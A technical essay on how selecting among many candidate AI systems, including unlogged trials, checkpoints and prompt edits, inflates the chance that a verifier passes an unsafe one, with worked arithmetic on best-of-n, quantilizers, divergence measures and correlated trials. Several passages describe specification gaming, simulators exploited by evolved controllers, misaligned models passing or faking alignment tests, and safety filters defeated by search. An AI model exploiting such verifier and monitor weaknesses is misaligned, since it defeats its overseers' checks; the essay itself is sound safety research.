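# Counting unlogged developer trials as selection pressure in safety bounds

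## What a safety bound assumes about how a system was chosen

A safety bound is an upper limit on the probability that a system will cause some stated kind of harm. Aviation and nuclear power have used such bounds for decades, and some researchers want them for AI systems too. The bound normally comes from a check with a known or estimated error rate. A developer builds a system, runs the check, and infers from a pass that the probability of harm is low. This inference is weaker if the developer built many systems, checked them all and kept the one that did best. The pass then depends partly on how many systems the developer tried, so a bound that leaves out this search is too optimistic.

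### World model, specification and verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of such a claim in three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world. A safety specification describes, in the same terms, which of those changes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For a driverless car, the specification might be a rulebook about lawful driving and collisions, and the world model might be a set of scenarios with roads, weather and other people.

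Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength, from no quantitative guarantee (level 0), through ad hoc tests and automated attempts to provoke failures, to a proof short enough for a person to read and check (level 10). They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The whole scale matters for counting trials, so "verifier" here means any procedure that scores or accepts a candidate, by proof, simulation or test, against a world model and a safety specification.

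The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". If a simulator has the wrong friction, or a specification forbids collisions but omits crushed toes, the verifier can work flawlessly and still pass a dangerous machine. A measurable proxy for harm also tends to become unreliable once somebody optimises for it, even when it tracks real harm well in ordinary cases. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as an instance of Goodhart's law. And a verifier that tests a system rather than proving it safe covers a finite number of situations, so a bad system can pass by luck.

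Proponents already recognise these problems. They answer that every strategy for AI safety rests on assumptions about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the method only relocates the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* urges extreme scepticism towards claims that such methods will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Even the more sympathetic *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that they could not yet support strong assurances about the most advanced systems. A useful check does exist for a narrow machine with a decent simulator, though how useful it is depends on the search that came before it.

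Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "agnostic" about how the AI system came into being. If the world model and the specification are correct and the verifier is sound, they are right to be, because a valid proof covers a system no matter how its developer found it. But how the system was chosen can matter when any of these might be wrong. To handle an imperfect world model, they suggest assuming that it goes wrong with at most some small probability at each time step, and weakening the guarantee as the steps add up. That works if the small probability holds for the system the developer finally selects. A probability estimated from typical systems may not hold for one that the developer kept because the model gave it a high score.

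### A controller for a warehouse robot

Suppose a firm wants a controller for a robot that carries loads through a warehouse where people work. The world model is a physics simulator. The specification is that the robot never strikes a person. The verifier runs each controller through a batch of simulated shifts, scores it, and accepts it if the score is high enough.

A *trial* is one candidate system (a prompt, seed, setting or saved copy) whose verifier score a developer saw and could act on. The *base distribution* is the distribution of candidates the firm would produce if nobody looked at any score. A *false pass* is a candidate that the verifier accepts but that is unsafe in the real world. The *false-pass rate*, ε, is the probability that a candidate drawn from the base distribution is a false pass.

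Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000, the regulator tolerates a 1 in 100 chance that the deployed controller is unsafe, and the firm's file lists 40 recorded runs. (These numbers are invented, and a real firm would struggle to establish ε.) If the deployed controller were a single draw from the base distribution, the risk would be a thousandth of what the regulator allows. But the firm chose it from at least 40 runs. The firm may also have made *unlogged trials*, which influenced the final choice but appear in no record given to the safety assessor, and these can outnumber the recorded runs.

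### Why a pass means less after a search

In the first case, the firm builds one controller, checks it once, and it passes. The engineers designed it without reference to the verifier's mistakes, so it would be a considerable coincidence if it passed because of one.

The firm might instead build many controllers and keep the one with the best score. That score may reflect good engineering or a verifier error in the candidate's favour, and the developer, who sees only the score, cannot tell which. Each additional candidate adds another chance of such an error, and keeping the best score favours candidates that benefited from one. At worst, the chance of selecting a false pass grows in proportion to the number of trials.

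*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a respectable case for the opposing view that rejecting failed systems and redrawing at random does not make a pass less informative. In its example, a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI (one with the intended goals) only 10% of the time, and 90% of aligned systems pass a test that 90% of misaligned ones fail. According to the post, training against the test would probably produce misaligned systems that the test no longer catches. If the developer instead draws ideas at random, discards every failure and stops at the first pass, the system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failures came before it.

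This is correct, and it explains why testing finished candidates is less dangerous than training on the test. But the 1 in 100,000 figure still does not hold for a firm that redraws until a candidate passes. It is the chance that a single draw is both unsafe and accepted, and a single draw may well be rejected, in which case the firm deploys nothing. A firm that keeps redrawing will always have something to deploy, so its risk rises from ε to the share of unsafe controllers among those that pass, but no further. The size of the increase depends on how often candidates pass.

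The ceiling also assumes that the developer decides what to try next without using earlier scores and stops at the first acceptable score. The post acknowledges that people normally do use earlier scores and aim for the highest score they can get. Among controllers that pass, those with the highest scores may include far more than their share of verifier errors.

### Chance noise and fixed error

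A search can turn up verifier errors of two quite different kinds, and they need different remedies.

One kind of error is chance noise in a finite test. If the simulated shifts are drawn at random, a mediocre controller may get an easy batch and score well. The firm then keeps it, and the score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Even if the noise averages out to zero over all candidates, it inflates the winners' scores on average, because lucky errors helped them win. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) adds that the bias gets worse when a rule accepts only apparent improvements and most proposed changes are harmful.

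*RLDISCOVER* (2026) used language models to evolve new learning algorithms and kept the highest-scoring candidate on each task. For nine tasks, the researchers then ran that candidate again, independently of the original score. The new score was lower on seven tasks and higher on two. The drops were small, at most 0.071 on the project's fitness scale, and seven out of nine is thin evidence on its own, but the direction is what the theory predicts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a company can gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes, by entering several private variants and publishing only the best score, even if the variants are identical.

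Testing on fresh data exposes this kind of error because the winner's luck does not carry over to a new batch of shifts, so its average score falls back towards its true value. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a controller that balances a pole on a physical cart, recommends a version of this as routine practice, with a small evaluation to find a shortlist and a longer one to choose from it.

The other kind is a fixed error in the world model. For example, the simulator may give the warehouse floor too much grip. A controller that brakes late will then stop in time on every simulated shift, including a thousand new ones, because they all have the same floor.

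*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a clear example of the mechanism from 1997. An engineer named Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds candidate designs and selects them by score, to develop software to control the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately found solutions with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied forces so large that a number in the simulator overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness. The software would have been disastrous on a real ship, but more simulated landings would not have revealed the problem because they would have used the same faulty arithmetic.

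Modern simulators have subtler faults. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot moves, trained walking controllers inside several versions of it, and ran those controllers in a separate physics model. Controllers trained in the simplest versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. The network had learned from recordings that contained no falls, and training had led the controllers into situations far from anything in those recordings.

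Checking the simulator against held-out recordings did not help much either. Singh fine-tuned the published network into 18 more simulators. All 18 predicted held-out walking better than the original at short range, but 13 produced controllers that failed. These results come from a single robot, and a physics model that Singh built stood in for reality. A learned black-box simulator ranks near the bottom of the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for world models, so a carefully audited model should do better.

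In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the general effect simulation optimisation bias and warn that a controller that benefits from modelling errors can damage the robot. The effect also occurs outside robotics. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a stylised case in which analysts randomise their historical data and keep separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The model still predicts a benefit that is entirely illusory, because the option it ranks highest lies where data are sparse and the model has the wrong functional form.

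The warehouse robot's ε of 1 in 100,000 covers error from noise and error from the simulator's mismatch with a real floor. The firm can reduce the noise error by re-running its chosen controller on new shifts. It has to reduce the mismatch error by comparing the simulator with a real floor in the situations where that controller takes the robot.

### What counts as a trial

People who think of a trial as a full training run will count too few. At least these five choices belong in the tally:

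- Each rewording of the instructions to a language model that writes or steers the controller makes a new candidate, once somebody has scored the result.
- A new random seed changes only the chance elements of training, yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts an experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which different seeds alone gave learning curves that did not overlap.
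- Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer picks before training, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites a run of studies in which results depended heavily on them.
- Checkpoints are copies saved in the course of a run, and some software libraries choose among them automatically, as *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so selection can happen without anyone deciding to select.
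- A restart counts whenever someone abandoned the earlier attempt because its scores looked poor, even if that attempt never produced a finished system.

Checkpoints are the easiest of these to overlook. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots doing household tasks, compared the best of about 20 checkpoints in each run with the average of the last five. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 percentage points higher for one training method and 13.6 points higher for another. Part of that gap reflected a real decline, since some controllers got worse late in training (on one task, success fell from 97.0% to 27.2%). Picking an earlier checkpoint can therefore be sensible, but it is still a choice based on the score. The benchmark uses the average of the last five as its headline figure because a rule fixed in advance prevents this kind of choice.

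The same test settles most doubtful cases. A run that crashed before anyone scored it added no selection pressure, and neither did a setting that the firm fixed beforehand and never revisited. Looking briefly at a half-trained controller and deciding to carry on did add selection pressure. If each of the warehouse firm's 40 runs saved 20 scored checkpoints, the developer chose among 800 candidates, many of them near-copies, but the file would still list 40 runs.

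## How choosing the best of n candidates weakens a bound

The warehouse firm recorded 40 runs and deployed the controller with the highest score. If those runs were independent draws from the base distribution, the damage has a simple ceiling: a false pass is at most 40 times as likely as it would have been with a single draw. (Real runs resemble one another, and developers learn from earlier scores. Both facts change the figure, and both need their own treatment.)

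### Where the factor of n comes from

We can replace each controller's score with its quantile u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A controller at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the controllers the firm might have produced. If scores never tie, the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The best of n candidates lies below quantile u only if all n do. Each does with probability u, so if the candidates are independent, all n do with probability u^n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this step to derive the whole distribution of a best-of-n choice. Differentiating u^n gives a density of n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 at every quantile, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of ending up with a candidate at quantile u.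 Since u never exceeds 1, this factor never exceeds n. Selection therefore makes any property of the chosen controller, including a fault nobody has thought of, at most n times as likely as in a single draw.

A cruder argument gives the same upper bound. The firm can deploy a false pass only if at least one of its n candidates is a false pass, and the probability of that is at most n times ε. This argument holds even if the firm chooses a candidate for its speed or arbitrarily.

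The higher false passes rank among the candidates, the closer the firm comes to the ceiling. With n = 40, selection multiplies the chance of getting a candidate at the 99th percentile by 27, and at the 95th percentile by 5.4. Below about the 91st percentile the factor is less than 1, so selection protects the firm against false passes that rank there.

In the worst case, the verifier's errors always give false passes the highest scores. The firm then deploys a false pass whenever at least one of its candidates is one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For 40 runs with ε at 1 in 100,000, this is 4.00 in 10,000 to three significant figures, the same as the simple ceiling nε. The two differ noticeably only when nε is no longer small. At 100,000 runs, the ceiling is 100% and the exact probability is 63%.

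This worst case is plausible for a simulator exploit. No honest design could have beaten the perfect score of the aircraft-cable program.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the same problem in language models. Their system draws N responses to a prompt, discards those a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response that a separate reward model ranks highest. They construct a case in which the average errors of both the filter and the reward model approach zero as ε does, yet the risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N. So good average accuracy does not protect against a long enough search. At the warehouse firm's ε, about 69,000 trials would make a false pass more likely than not.

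They also simulate a toy case in which 39% of candidates are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe candidates are worse on average, but their reward scores are much noisier. The unsafe share of accepted results rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates keeps the share near 2.3%, so ranking by reward score causes the increase.

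The effect was much milder in real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts from a small open model, filtered them with Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to judge which survivors were unsafe. With one reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% for a single draw to 13.4% for the best of 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. Both tests used the same candidates and filter, so the direction of the change depended entirely on how the reward model ranked safe and unsafe survivors. Multiplying failure rates like these by 256 gives no useful bound, since even 0.5% times 256 exceeds 100%. The factor is useful when ε is tiny, as the warehouse firm claims it is, and nobody knows how the verifier ranks its own mistakes.

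### Selection factor and selection bits

The *selection factor* is the largest factor by which a selection process can multiply the probability of any event. When the process picks the best of n independent candidates and there are no ties, this factor is n. The number of *selection bits* is the base-2 logarithm of the selection factor, so doubling n adds one bit.

The firm's 40 runs amount to 5.3 bits. Its *break-even count*, the number of trials at which the bound reaches the tolerated risk, is the tolerated risk of 1 in 100 divided by the single-trial bound of 1 in 100,000. That gives 1,000 trials, or about 10 bits. (The exact worst-case formula gives 1,005, a difference too small to matter to a regulator.) Counting only the recorded runs, the firm has used a little over half of its safety margin in bits, and the number of trials could still grow 25-fold before the bound reached the tolerated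 risk. If the firm actually chose among 800 scored checkpoints, the bound would be 8 in 1,000, just under the tolerated risk.

Bits add up across separate choices. Suppose the firm picks the best of 40 braking modules and, independently, the best of 40 vision modules, then combines the winners. It has scored only 80 modules, but any of 1,600 pairs could have won, so a fault that appears only when two high-scoring modules are combined can become 1,600 times more likely. The two selections of 5.3 bits add up to 10.6 bits, which puts the risk at 1.6%, above the regulator's limit.

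### Quantilizers

The same arithmetic appears in a proposal for limiting how hard AI systems optimise. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that ranks possible actions by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The actions come from a base distribution that people consider reasonably safe, such as what a human might do. If q is 10%, the expected harm from relying on the quantilizer is at most 10 times the expected harm from relying on the base distribution, and if q is 1%, at most 100 times.

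*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the short proof. A quantilizer divides the base probability of each action inside the top fraction q by q, and gives actions outside it probability zero and an action on the boundary a probability in between. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so a quantilizer's selection factor is 1/q and its selection bits are log2(1/q).

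The firm can lower this ceiling by ranking its 40 controllers and deploying one chosen at random from the top four. The chance of deploying a false pass is then a quarter of the expected number of false passes among those four. That expected number is at most 40ε, so the selection factor falls from 40 to 10 and the ceiling falls to 1 in 10,000. In general, choosing at random from the top k of n gives a factor of n/k. The firm gives up some measured performance, and it has to accept whichever controller is drawn, because redrawing when an engineer prefers the top one raises the factor again.

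Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. A quantilizer with q = 1/40 has the same selection factor as best-of-40, but it always picks from the top 2.5% of the base distribution, while the best of 40 is in that range only 64% of the time.

Carey shows that the guarantee requires a ceiling on how far the true goal can exceed the measured one. When the measure can understate performance without limit, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. In his experiments, quantilizers did better than a full optimiser on all three simulated control tasks, but clearly better than plain imitation on only one. MIRI adds that results depend heavily on the base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

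Repeated selection can weaken a bound quickly because the factors multiply. *SPoRt* (2025), a method for certifying controllers, starts from a controller with a known probability ε of breaking a safety rule. It limits how much likelier a new controller may make each transition, then multiplies ε by those limits over the whole episode. Allowing a 1% increase per step multiplies ε by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The paper describes this as very conservative for long episodes. The warehouse firm avoids the problem because it selects a whole controller once instead of selecting again at each movement.

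A sceptic on the Alignment Forum argues that a quantilizer is really just an optimiser with a short output. Take a fixed pseudo-random list of draws from the base distribution. At least one of roughly the first 1/q entries is probably in the top fraction q, and giving its position takes about log2(1/q) bits. An optimiser limited to slightly more bits than that can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favours short descriptions, a strategy with a short description is not too rare, so a slightly stricter quantilizer will find something at least as good. The sceptic concludes that quantilizers add little to the old idea of restricting an AI's output.

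The argument is more useful for counting trials than its author intended. The verifier's scores contributed only one thing to the warehouse firm's choice, the number of the winning run, which is between 1 and 40 and takes 5.3 bits to state. However, the equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits. A constant of 10 bits hardly matters in theoretical work, but here it would be a factor of 1,024, the firm's entire safety margin.

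### Why KL divergence is the wrong measure for rare events

Language model researchers usually measure selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the selection factor. Both are calculated from the ratio of each possible result's probability after selection to its probability before. The selection factor is the maximum of this ratio, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the results that selection produces.

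Many papers gave the KL divergence for best-of-n as exactly log n − (n−1)/n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples almost never contain a duplicate. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the bound to continuous outputs and shows that equality holds if each output has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025)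 relies on the corrected result and studies a rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest.

For 40 trials the formula gives 2.71 nats. If an assessor knows only this number about the firm's search, the highest false-pass probability consistent with it is just under 0.30, about 700 times the 0.0004 that follows from the selection factor.

The mathematics behind that gap is sound. A process that deployed a false pass 29% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the base distribution, would have a KL divergence of about 2.7 nats, the same as the best of 40 independent runs. The best of 40 cannot behave like that, but its KL divergence alone does not rule it out. KL divergence is an average, and it can stay small while one rare result becomes far more likely. Raising the firm's false-pass probability from 1 in 100,000 to the full 1 in 100 takes only 0.06 nats, less than a third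 of the divergence of best-of-two.

Other measures fall in between. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so large ratios count more. Mroueh bounds it for best-of-n by (n−1)²/(2n−1), or 19.3 for 40 trials. With that value, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use for a related purpose caps the firm's risk at 1.4%, which is far better than 30% but still over the limit. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that gives large ratios more weight as its order rises. At order 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. As the order goes to infinity, Mroueh's best-of-n bound approaches log n, the logarithm of the selection factor.

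Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more extreme failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a developer trains a language model to score well on a learned reward model and penalises KL divergence from the original model. The reward is the true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero but are no more useful than the original model.

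The proof shifts a little probability onto the far tail. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. The selection factor for the same change is a billion, so choosing the best of 40 independent runs, or even 40 million, could not produce it. This limit is a strong reason to state a developer's search as a number of trials. Training directly on the verifier's score has no such limit, which is a reason not to apply the factor of n to a system trained that way.

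The heavy tail matters, since Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty lets usefulness grow without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. They tested two open reward models, both small by today's standards, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness, and give an example where dependence causes a problem. The proxy is right on average at every level of usefulness, but it is noisy for middling candidates and exact for the rest, so extreme scores come almost entirely from middling candidates whose scores the noise happened to raise.

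### Stopping at the first pass

Some developers try candidates one at a time and deploy the first that passes, rather than choosing the best of n. The deployed system is then a draw from the base distribution, conditional on passing. If p is the pass rate, conditioning multiplies the probability of every passing candidate by 1/p and that of every failing candidate by zero. The selection factor is therefore 1/p, and the risk bound is ε/p.

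That formula does not include the number of attempts. Suppose the pass rate p is 1 in 40 and ε is 1 in 100,000. A lucky developer passes on the first attempt and records one run. An unlucky developer passes on attempt 120; about 1 developer in 20 will need at least that many. If p and ε are known, both developers have deployed a system with the same 4 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe. Multiplying ε by the number of runs would give 1 in 100,000 for the lucky developer, which is far too low, and 12 in 10,000 for the unlucky one, which is three times too high.

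The lucky developer's risk would be ε only if they would have deployed nothing after a failure. A developer willing to make up to n attempts before giving up has an overall risk of (ε/p)·(1 − (1−p)^n), which never exceeds either nε or ε/p. The risk before the search depends on how many attempts the developer was willing to make, which a record of the attempts actually made does not show.

An assessor therefore needs the pass rate, and one success in one attempt gives very little information about it. The firm can improve the estimate by scoring a few hundred more draws from the base distribution after it has committed to its controller. This adds no selection pressure as long as nobody then switches to one of the new draws.

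If 1 in 4 controllers passes and a firm makes 40 runs, deploying the first to pass, or a random one of the passes, has a selection factor of 4. Deploying the highest scorer can have a factor of 40, and further runs increase it. A firm that has a sensible pass mark and does not need the last few points of performance should stop once a controller passes.

Raising the mark lowers p, which raises the factor, so it helps only if it lowers ε by a larger proportion. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of usefulness and have a sufficiently heavy tail, then past some point a higher mark selects for error, and the average usefulness of the candidates that pass falls back toward that of the base distribution.

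### Redrawing at random or training on the test

The same arithmetic applies to the Alignment Forum's defence of random redrawing. If 10% of ideas work and the test is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 attempts, nine aligned systems and nine misaligned ones pass. The pass rate is therefore 18%, which makes the selection factor 5.6. Multiplying the 9% of attempts that are misaligned and pass by 5.6 gives the 50% in the example.

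Random redrawing cannot make a weak test reliable, a limitation conceded in that argument. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. The proposed remedy is to combine several independent detectors. In the original example, a second test of equal quality would raise the chance of alignment from 50% after one pass to 90% after two. This requires the tests to fail for different reasons, which two batches of shifts in the same faulty simulator do not.

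The assumption that the developer knows the base rate is more fragile. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. A system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. One that passes after nine failures has only a 21% chance, because the failures are evidence that none of the ideas work. The unlucky developer therefore does have reason to worry, but a record that omits the failures would not show it.

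A published reply disputes the recommendation on different grounds, arguing that developers should sometimes train on their tests. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing system is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier aligned systems are to pass than misaligned ones. Redrawing starts at odds of 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies them by 9 to give even odds. Training on the test may make every system pass, so passing would carry no information. But if the training also raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, a passing system would be aligned 60% of the time, compared with 50% under redrawing. According to the reply, this is most plausible early on, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values are still forming. The reply also argues that a good test is best used to identify and drop bad training ideas, rather than to keep drawing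 from the same list.

The reply is right about probability, but it creates a serious difficulty for a safety bound. The developer must get the 60% from a source other than the test it trained on, because every candidate now passes that test. Dropping bad ideas raises a similar problem. Each lesson changes the distribution from which the next candidate comes, so an ε that the firm estimated for the old distribution may not hold for the new one.

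## Counting trials that resemble one another

Suppose a language model writes the warehouse robot's controller, and an engineer makes 1,000 small edits to its prompt and scores each resulting controller. Most of these controllers will behave alike. If the original brakes too late, most of the others probably do too, so the firm has had fewer separate chances of a false pass than if it had built 1,000 controllers from scratch. The number of independent trials equivalent to these edits depends on which effect of the search one wants to reproduce. In the example below, four calculations give about 2, 12, 143 and 251.

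The example assumes that the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that any two have a correlation of 0.75. The engineer makes all the edits before looking at any score, because using earlier scores to choose later edits raises a separate problem. We can then write each score as √0.75·F + √0.25·X, where F and X are standard normal variables. F is drawn once and reflects the wording that all the edits share, while X is drawn separately for each edit and reflects what that edit changed. F therefore accounts for three-quarters of each score's variance.

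### The expected best score

When no candidate is truly better than the rest, a formula gives the size of the winner's curse. Write m_n for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal scores. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, give the approximation

m_n ≈ (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/n) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(n·e)),

where Z⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the normal curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For the warehouse firm's 40 recorded runs it gives about 2.2, so the winner would score 2.2 standard deviations above average by luck alone. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, compares the formula with a simulation of 100 trials and gets 2.53 from the formula and 2.50 from the simulation.

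The formula comes from finance, where analysts test thousands of trading strategies on historical data and present the best. They usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) correct this score for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The deflated ratio is the confidence with which an investor can say the winner beats the best score expected from that many worthless strategies. In the blog post's example, a strategy picked from 100 trials has a high annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, but its deflated ratio is 0.90, below the customary 0.95. The post is wrong to describe this as a 10% chance that the strategy earns nothing, because the calculation does not account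 for how many strategies work in the first place.

Correlation lowers the expected maximum. The shared part F shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which edit scores highest, and it averages out to zero. Scores differ only because of the edits' own parts, which have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The expected best score is therefore √(1 − ρ)·m_n, which for 1,000 edits is 0.5 × 3.24, or 1.62. The edits thus raise the expected maximum about as much as 12 independent trials, which would give 1.63.

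Backtrader, a software library for testing trading strategies, uses a different formula, ρ + (1 − ρ)·K, where K is the raw number of trials. This gives 251 when rounded up. The formula correctly gives one trial when the correlation is 1 and K trials when it is 0, but for correlations in between it is a linear interpolation that is not based on the expected maximum. The best of 251 independent scores would average about 2.8, far above 1.62.

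The library can also discount for correlation twice. Its function for the expected maximum normally estimates the spread of scores from the trials themselves, and correlation has already reduced that spread from 1 to 0.5. With that spread, the raw count of 1,000 gives the correct 1.62, while the discounted count of 251 gives only about 1.4. The library's function for the deflated ratio assumes 10 independent trials unless the user supplies another number, which is too lenient for anyone who has tried 1,000.

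### The participation ratio

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measures the effective number of trials, K_eff, by a spectral participation ratio, K²/‖Σ‖², where K is the number of trials, Σ is their correlation matrix, and ‖Σ‖² is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. When every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ²). For the 1,000 edits, K_eff is 1,000/562.9, or about 1.8.

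The ratio measures how many independent directions the scores vary in. One shared direction dominates here, so the ratio is close to 1 and further edits barely change it. Ten edits would give 1.65 and a million would give 1.78, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/ρ². But a developer who tries a million edits will find a much better score than one who tries ten, because selection acts on the parts of the scores that the edits do not share.

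Nikolopoulos tested the ratio by simulating searches through worthless strategies and recording the largest absolute test statistic. The ratio worked well for families of exact copies. With 500 strategies in 10 such families, K_eff was 10.1, and the largest statistic averaged 1.90, close to the predicted 1.95. Using the raw count of 500 would have given a prediction of 3.27.

The predictions were worse when family members differed. For a single family with a correlation of 0.8, K_eff was 1.6 and the predicted winner was 1.01, but the actual winner averaged 2.07. At the same correlation, the actual winner exceeded the prediction by 41% with five families, 33% with 10 and 11% with 100. These results are less favourable than Nikolopoulos's claim that the approximation degrades only at the extreme, where the search is close to one noisy family. An assessor who relied on K_eff would have underestimated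 the effect of the search in all four cases.

In a simulation closer to what AI developers do, Nikolopoulos tuned XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, over 400 combinations of settings on pure noise. K_eff was only 2.9, yet the winner averaged 2.56 and looked statistically significant 88% of the time. In his simulations with independent strategies, producing a winner that strong took about 50 strategies. On fresh data the tuned winner averaged 0.79, about the same as a strategy chosen without looking at any score.

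Thresholds are one reason that similar predictions can lead to different actions. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 sets of predictions with a correlation of 0.9, for which K_eff was 1.24. He then turned each set into trades, using a rule that traded only on sufficiently strong predictions. Under the strictest fixed rule, K_eff rose to 3.34 and the average winner rose from 1.82 to 2.63. Two almost identical sets of predictions can cross a high threshold on different days. A controller that brakes when an estimated distance falls below a limit also has a threshold, so similar distance estimates do not guarantee similar braking.

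Nikolopoulos does not claim that K_eff determines extreme scores for every pattern of correlation, and he relies on simulations because his derivations are heuristic. His scaling result requires K_eff to grow without limit, which it cannot do for a single family of edits. One of his bounds contains a term that grows with the raw number of trials, and that term is small only when the edits in a family are nearly identical.

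### The chance of at least one false pass

A safety bound concerns the probability that the search turned up a false pass, which the average best score does not determine. In finance, López de Prado and Lewis similarly want to control the chance of even one false discovery, because investors normally see only the best strategy. They compare this to a factory that builds only one car for everyone to use, so that everyone crashes if it is defective. The warehouse firm also deploys only one controller.

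The normal score represents the verifier's error in a candidate's favour. A candidate falsely passes if its error exceeds 4.26 standard deviations, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening for a single candidate. For a given value of the shared part F, the 1,000 edits are independent, so the chance that none crosses the threshold is Φ((4.26 − √0.75·F)/0.5)^1000, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Averaging this numerically over F leaves a 1.43 in 1,000 chance that at least one edit crosses, which is 143 times the chance for a single trial.

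| Calculation | Equivalent independent trials | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.8 | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Same expected best score | 12 | 12 in 100,000 |
| Same chance of at least one false pass | 143 | 143 in 100,000 |
| Average-correlation formula | 251 | 251 in 100,000 |
| Raw count | 1,000 | 1,000 in 100,000 |

An assessor who used the participation ratio would understate the risk about 80-fold, and one who matched the expected best score would understate it about 12-fold. The average-correlation formula happens to overstate the risk here. If a false pass had a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the correct number would be about 510, but the formula would still give 251.

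For normal scores, correlation reduces the effective number of trials less as the event becomes rarer. At a threshold that a single trial crosses 1 time in 100, the 1,000 edits count as only 24 independent trials, because the shared part of their scores often pushes many of them over together. This happens less at higher thresholds. Suppose one edit scores exactly at the 1 in 100,000 threshold. Another edit then has an expected score of 3.20 with a standard deviation of 0.66, so it has about a 5% chance of crossing too. At the 1 in 10 billion threshold, the chance is 0.8%, because the expected score is further below the threshold and the standard deviation is the same. In the limit, crossings almost never coincide, so the 1,000 edits count as 1,000 independent trials and the selection factor is still 1,000 at any correlation below 1.

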